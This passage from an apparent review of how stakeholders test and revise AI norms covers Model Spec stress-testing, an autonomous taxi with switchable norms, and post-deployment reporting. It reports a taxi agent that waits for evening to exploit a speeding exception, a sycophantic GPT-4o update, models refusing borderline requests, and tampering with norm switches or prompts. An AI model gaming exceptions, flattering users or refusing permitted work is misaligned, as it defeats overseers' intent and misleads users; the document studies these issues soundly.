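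Each conversation in this test comes with a short note telling the grader what counts as compliance. Guo and Wolfe found that these notes made the grading more accurate, although in theory the Model Spec should be enough. The results therefore show how well the models follow what OpenAI meant, including things the Spec's text may not make clear. Grading the same answers with and without the notes would help to separate compliance with the text from compliance with the intent. If a grader judging taxi stops needed a note to understand "nearby", the parties would know to define that word.

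### Stress-testing the text

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for faults in the text more directly:

1. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values. Language models then wrote requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs, without any caveats.
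2. Twelve models answered the requests. Another model scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value, and the researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores.
3. Three judge models checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, and the majority verdict counted.

More than 70,000 of about 300,000 distinct requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the twelve models. The table shows the judges' verdicts on two samples of 1,000 requests. "Failed" includes answers whose compliance the judges found ambiguous.

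| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random requests | Requests on which they strongly disagreed |
|---|---:|---:|
| All passed | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| Some passed and some failed | 22.8% | 77.0% |
| All failed | 1.1% | 5.1% |

The last row is the best evidence of a problem in the text. If the models give very different answers and all of them fail, there may be no answer that passes. The researchers found one such case, where the instruction to assume that users have good intentions conflicts with the rules on dangerous information. When a request could serve research or harm, answering may break one rule and refusing may break the other.

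Zhang and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that disagreement between models strongly predicts problems in the specification. In 77% of the requests with strong disagreement, the judges passed at least one answer, so unless they were wrong, the specification allowed an acceptable answer that other models missed. Even when every model fails, the cause may be a fault they share from training. For example, all five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Under the Model Spec, they should present views from any point on the opinion spectrum, but also be accurate. The verdicts alone don't show whether OpenAI should change the model or the specification.

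The text can also have gaps that a pass does not reveal. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all five models declined to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and some offered nothing else, but the judges passed them all because the text contained no guidance on which response was better.

The judges also disagreed with each other. Any two gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. One request was for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The model o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it for leaving out well-established science. A revised specification could settle this by stating whether an omission can make an answer inaccurate. For the taxi,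 the stops on which judge models disagree would be a good agenda for the next meeting between the company and the police.

### Switching norms on and off

Once the parties have found a fault, they need a way to correct it. π-NoCCHIO, Alcaraz's system for training the taxi on stakeholders' arguments, lets a human operator attach one of these labels to each norm:

- **On:** the norm applies, whatever exceptions the stakeholders have argued for.
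- **Off:** the norm does not apply.
- **None:** the stakeholder models' arguments decide.

The agent's observations include the labels, which change at random during training so that it learns to respond to them. Alcaraz tested this by forcing the speed limit to apply, with a probability of 10%, in situations where the taxi would have been exempt. The trained taxi complied. An operator who noticed the taxi waiting for evening could therefore stop it from speeding without retraining it. However, the test only involved switching on one norm.

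The operator cannot add a norm this way, because the agent has never learned to follow it. Adding a ban on stopping in cycle lanes requires retraining, and so does changing the parking distance from 40 metres to 100. A separate program could imitate the longer distance by turning on the stopping ban whenever a car park is within 100 metres. But the taxi would only react to the ban being turned on, and would not have learned to plan its pick-ups around the new distance.

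Attackers could also tamper with the switches. Alcaraz suggests leaving the most sensitive norms without a switch, so nobody can turn them off.

### Choosing a route for revision

Language models and supervised agents offer other ways to change a norm. The comparison below is based on how each method works, because there seems to be no experiment that tests them all on the same amendment.

| Route | Speed | Reliability | Who can make the change |
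|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the prompt | Almost immediate | The model may misread the instruction or give way to a user's request | Anyone with access to the prompt |
| Add or remove a retrieved case | Almost immediate | Depends on the system finding the case and applying it properly | Whoever maintains the collection, which could include stakeholders |
| Change a rule in a supervisor | Fast, once someone has checked it against the other rules | High for actions the supervisor can recognise and block, but the agent may not plan ahead | An engineer, with stakeholders reading the rule |
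| Retrain on an amended constitution | Slow | Uncertain until the developer has tested the new model | The developer |

Prompts are easy to change, even without permission. Chan gives the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which made frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025 after an unauthorised change to its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. A taxi company that relied on a prompt would need to control who could edit it and keep a record of every version.

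Retraining has a different weakness because the specification and the model's behaviour can change separately. Chan warns that developers might respond to public input by amending the specification without changing the model. Ahmed and colleagues cite an example of the reverse, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's specification. Developers therefore have to repeat the tests after every round of training, even if the norms haven't changed.

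Stakeholders also need to know when the text changes. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute noted in *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* that Anthropic had made no public commitment to share updates to its constitution. The Institute also objected that letting the model balance competing principles itself left the intended behaviour unspecified when values conflicted.

When a change is urgent, it makes sense to add a rule to the agent's supervisor first and retrain the agent later. If an accident leads a city to ban stopping outside schools, an engineer can add the ban to the taxi's supervisor the same day. The developer can later retrain the taxi to arrange a different pick-up point before it sets off.

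### Noticing when norms no longer fit

These routes are useful only if someone notices that a norm needs changing. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, propose monitoring for this need in systems made up of people, organisations and the agents that act for them. Such a system is in value-norm equilibrium when its members can follow its norms without acting against their values. The equilibrium may not last, because members come and go, their values change, and new laws or technologies affect the norms.

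To detect a mismatch, Ajmeri and colleagues would track violations, objections, loss of trust, and whether people find a norm unfair or burdensome. Counting violations alone would not be enough, since people may obey a norm only because they fear punishment. A pattern of violations suggests a problem, though a single one may mean nothing. Members could also test a norm by deliberately breaking it in a low-risk way and explaining why. Software would combine these signals into measures of misalignment for individuals, groups and the whole system.

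When misalignment becomes large or persistent enough, the organisation can revise its norms, using software to suggest amendments and methods from voting theory and argumentation to help choose between them. Members can also reflect on their values and perhaps change their priorities. Norms need to change quickly enough to stay relevant but slowly enough that people can still coordinate.

The paper is a research agenda that lists six open challenges and reports no experiment. One challenge is to work out how much misalignment should trigger a revision. In the taxi example, that threshold would determine how many cyclists have to complain before anyone reconsiders a rule, so cyclists should have a say in setting it.

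Treating changes in values as a route to equilibrium is also risky, because the measure of misalignment improves whether the taxis stop elsewhere or residents give up objecting to taxis outside their homes. Ajmeri and colleagues want reflection to respect autonomy and pluralism, and they accept that some disobedience can be good for a system. A city could guard against this by reporting separately how much of an improvement came from new rules and how much from people changing their minds.

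### What stakeholders should see after deployment

Chan recommends that developers publish test results for each behaviour in a specification, continue to report results after deployment, and link serious incidents to the rules they broke. An incident report should cover how severe the incident was, how the developer investigated it, what the developer did about it, and what will change to prevent another. For the taxi, useful evidence would also include:

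- **Violations of each norm.** π-NoCCHIO normally adds violations together, but Alcaraz notes that it can report each norm separately.
- **Use of each exception.** The record should show whether the taxi helped to create the exception. Without this, the taxi that waited for evening would have a spotless record.
- **Operator overrides.** If operators keep switching off the same norm, the parties probably need to amend it.
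- **Objections from people outside the taxi.** Ratings from passengers will not show that a cyclist had to swerve.

Publishing scores can also create pressure to show good results, which Chan warns could lead developers to write vague specifications or leave out behaviour that is hard to achieve. A taxi company could raise its score just by replacing the parking rule with "stop considerately". Stakeholders should therefore see the old and new wording next to the scores, and the company should test the taxi against both.

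### Has anyone completed the cycle?

No published project appears to have had stakeholders review a trained agent, change its norms in response, and then review the retrained agent. OpenAI's study comparing public views with its Model Spec comes closest, since participants' judgements led to changes in the text, but OpenAI does not report asking them to judge a model trained on the amended version. In the food donation project, participants inspected and corrected models of their own judgement, but they did so before the algorithm went into use.

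Alcaraz's taxi would be a good place to try the full cycle because it is so quick to train. A researcher could show real taxi operators and police officers the taxi waiting for evening, ask them what "late" should mean, and retrain the taxi on their answer. The same people could then come back to see whether it did what they had in mind.
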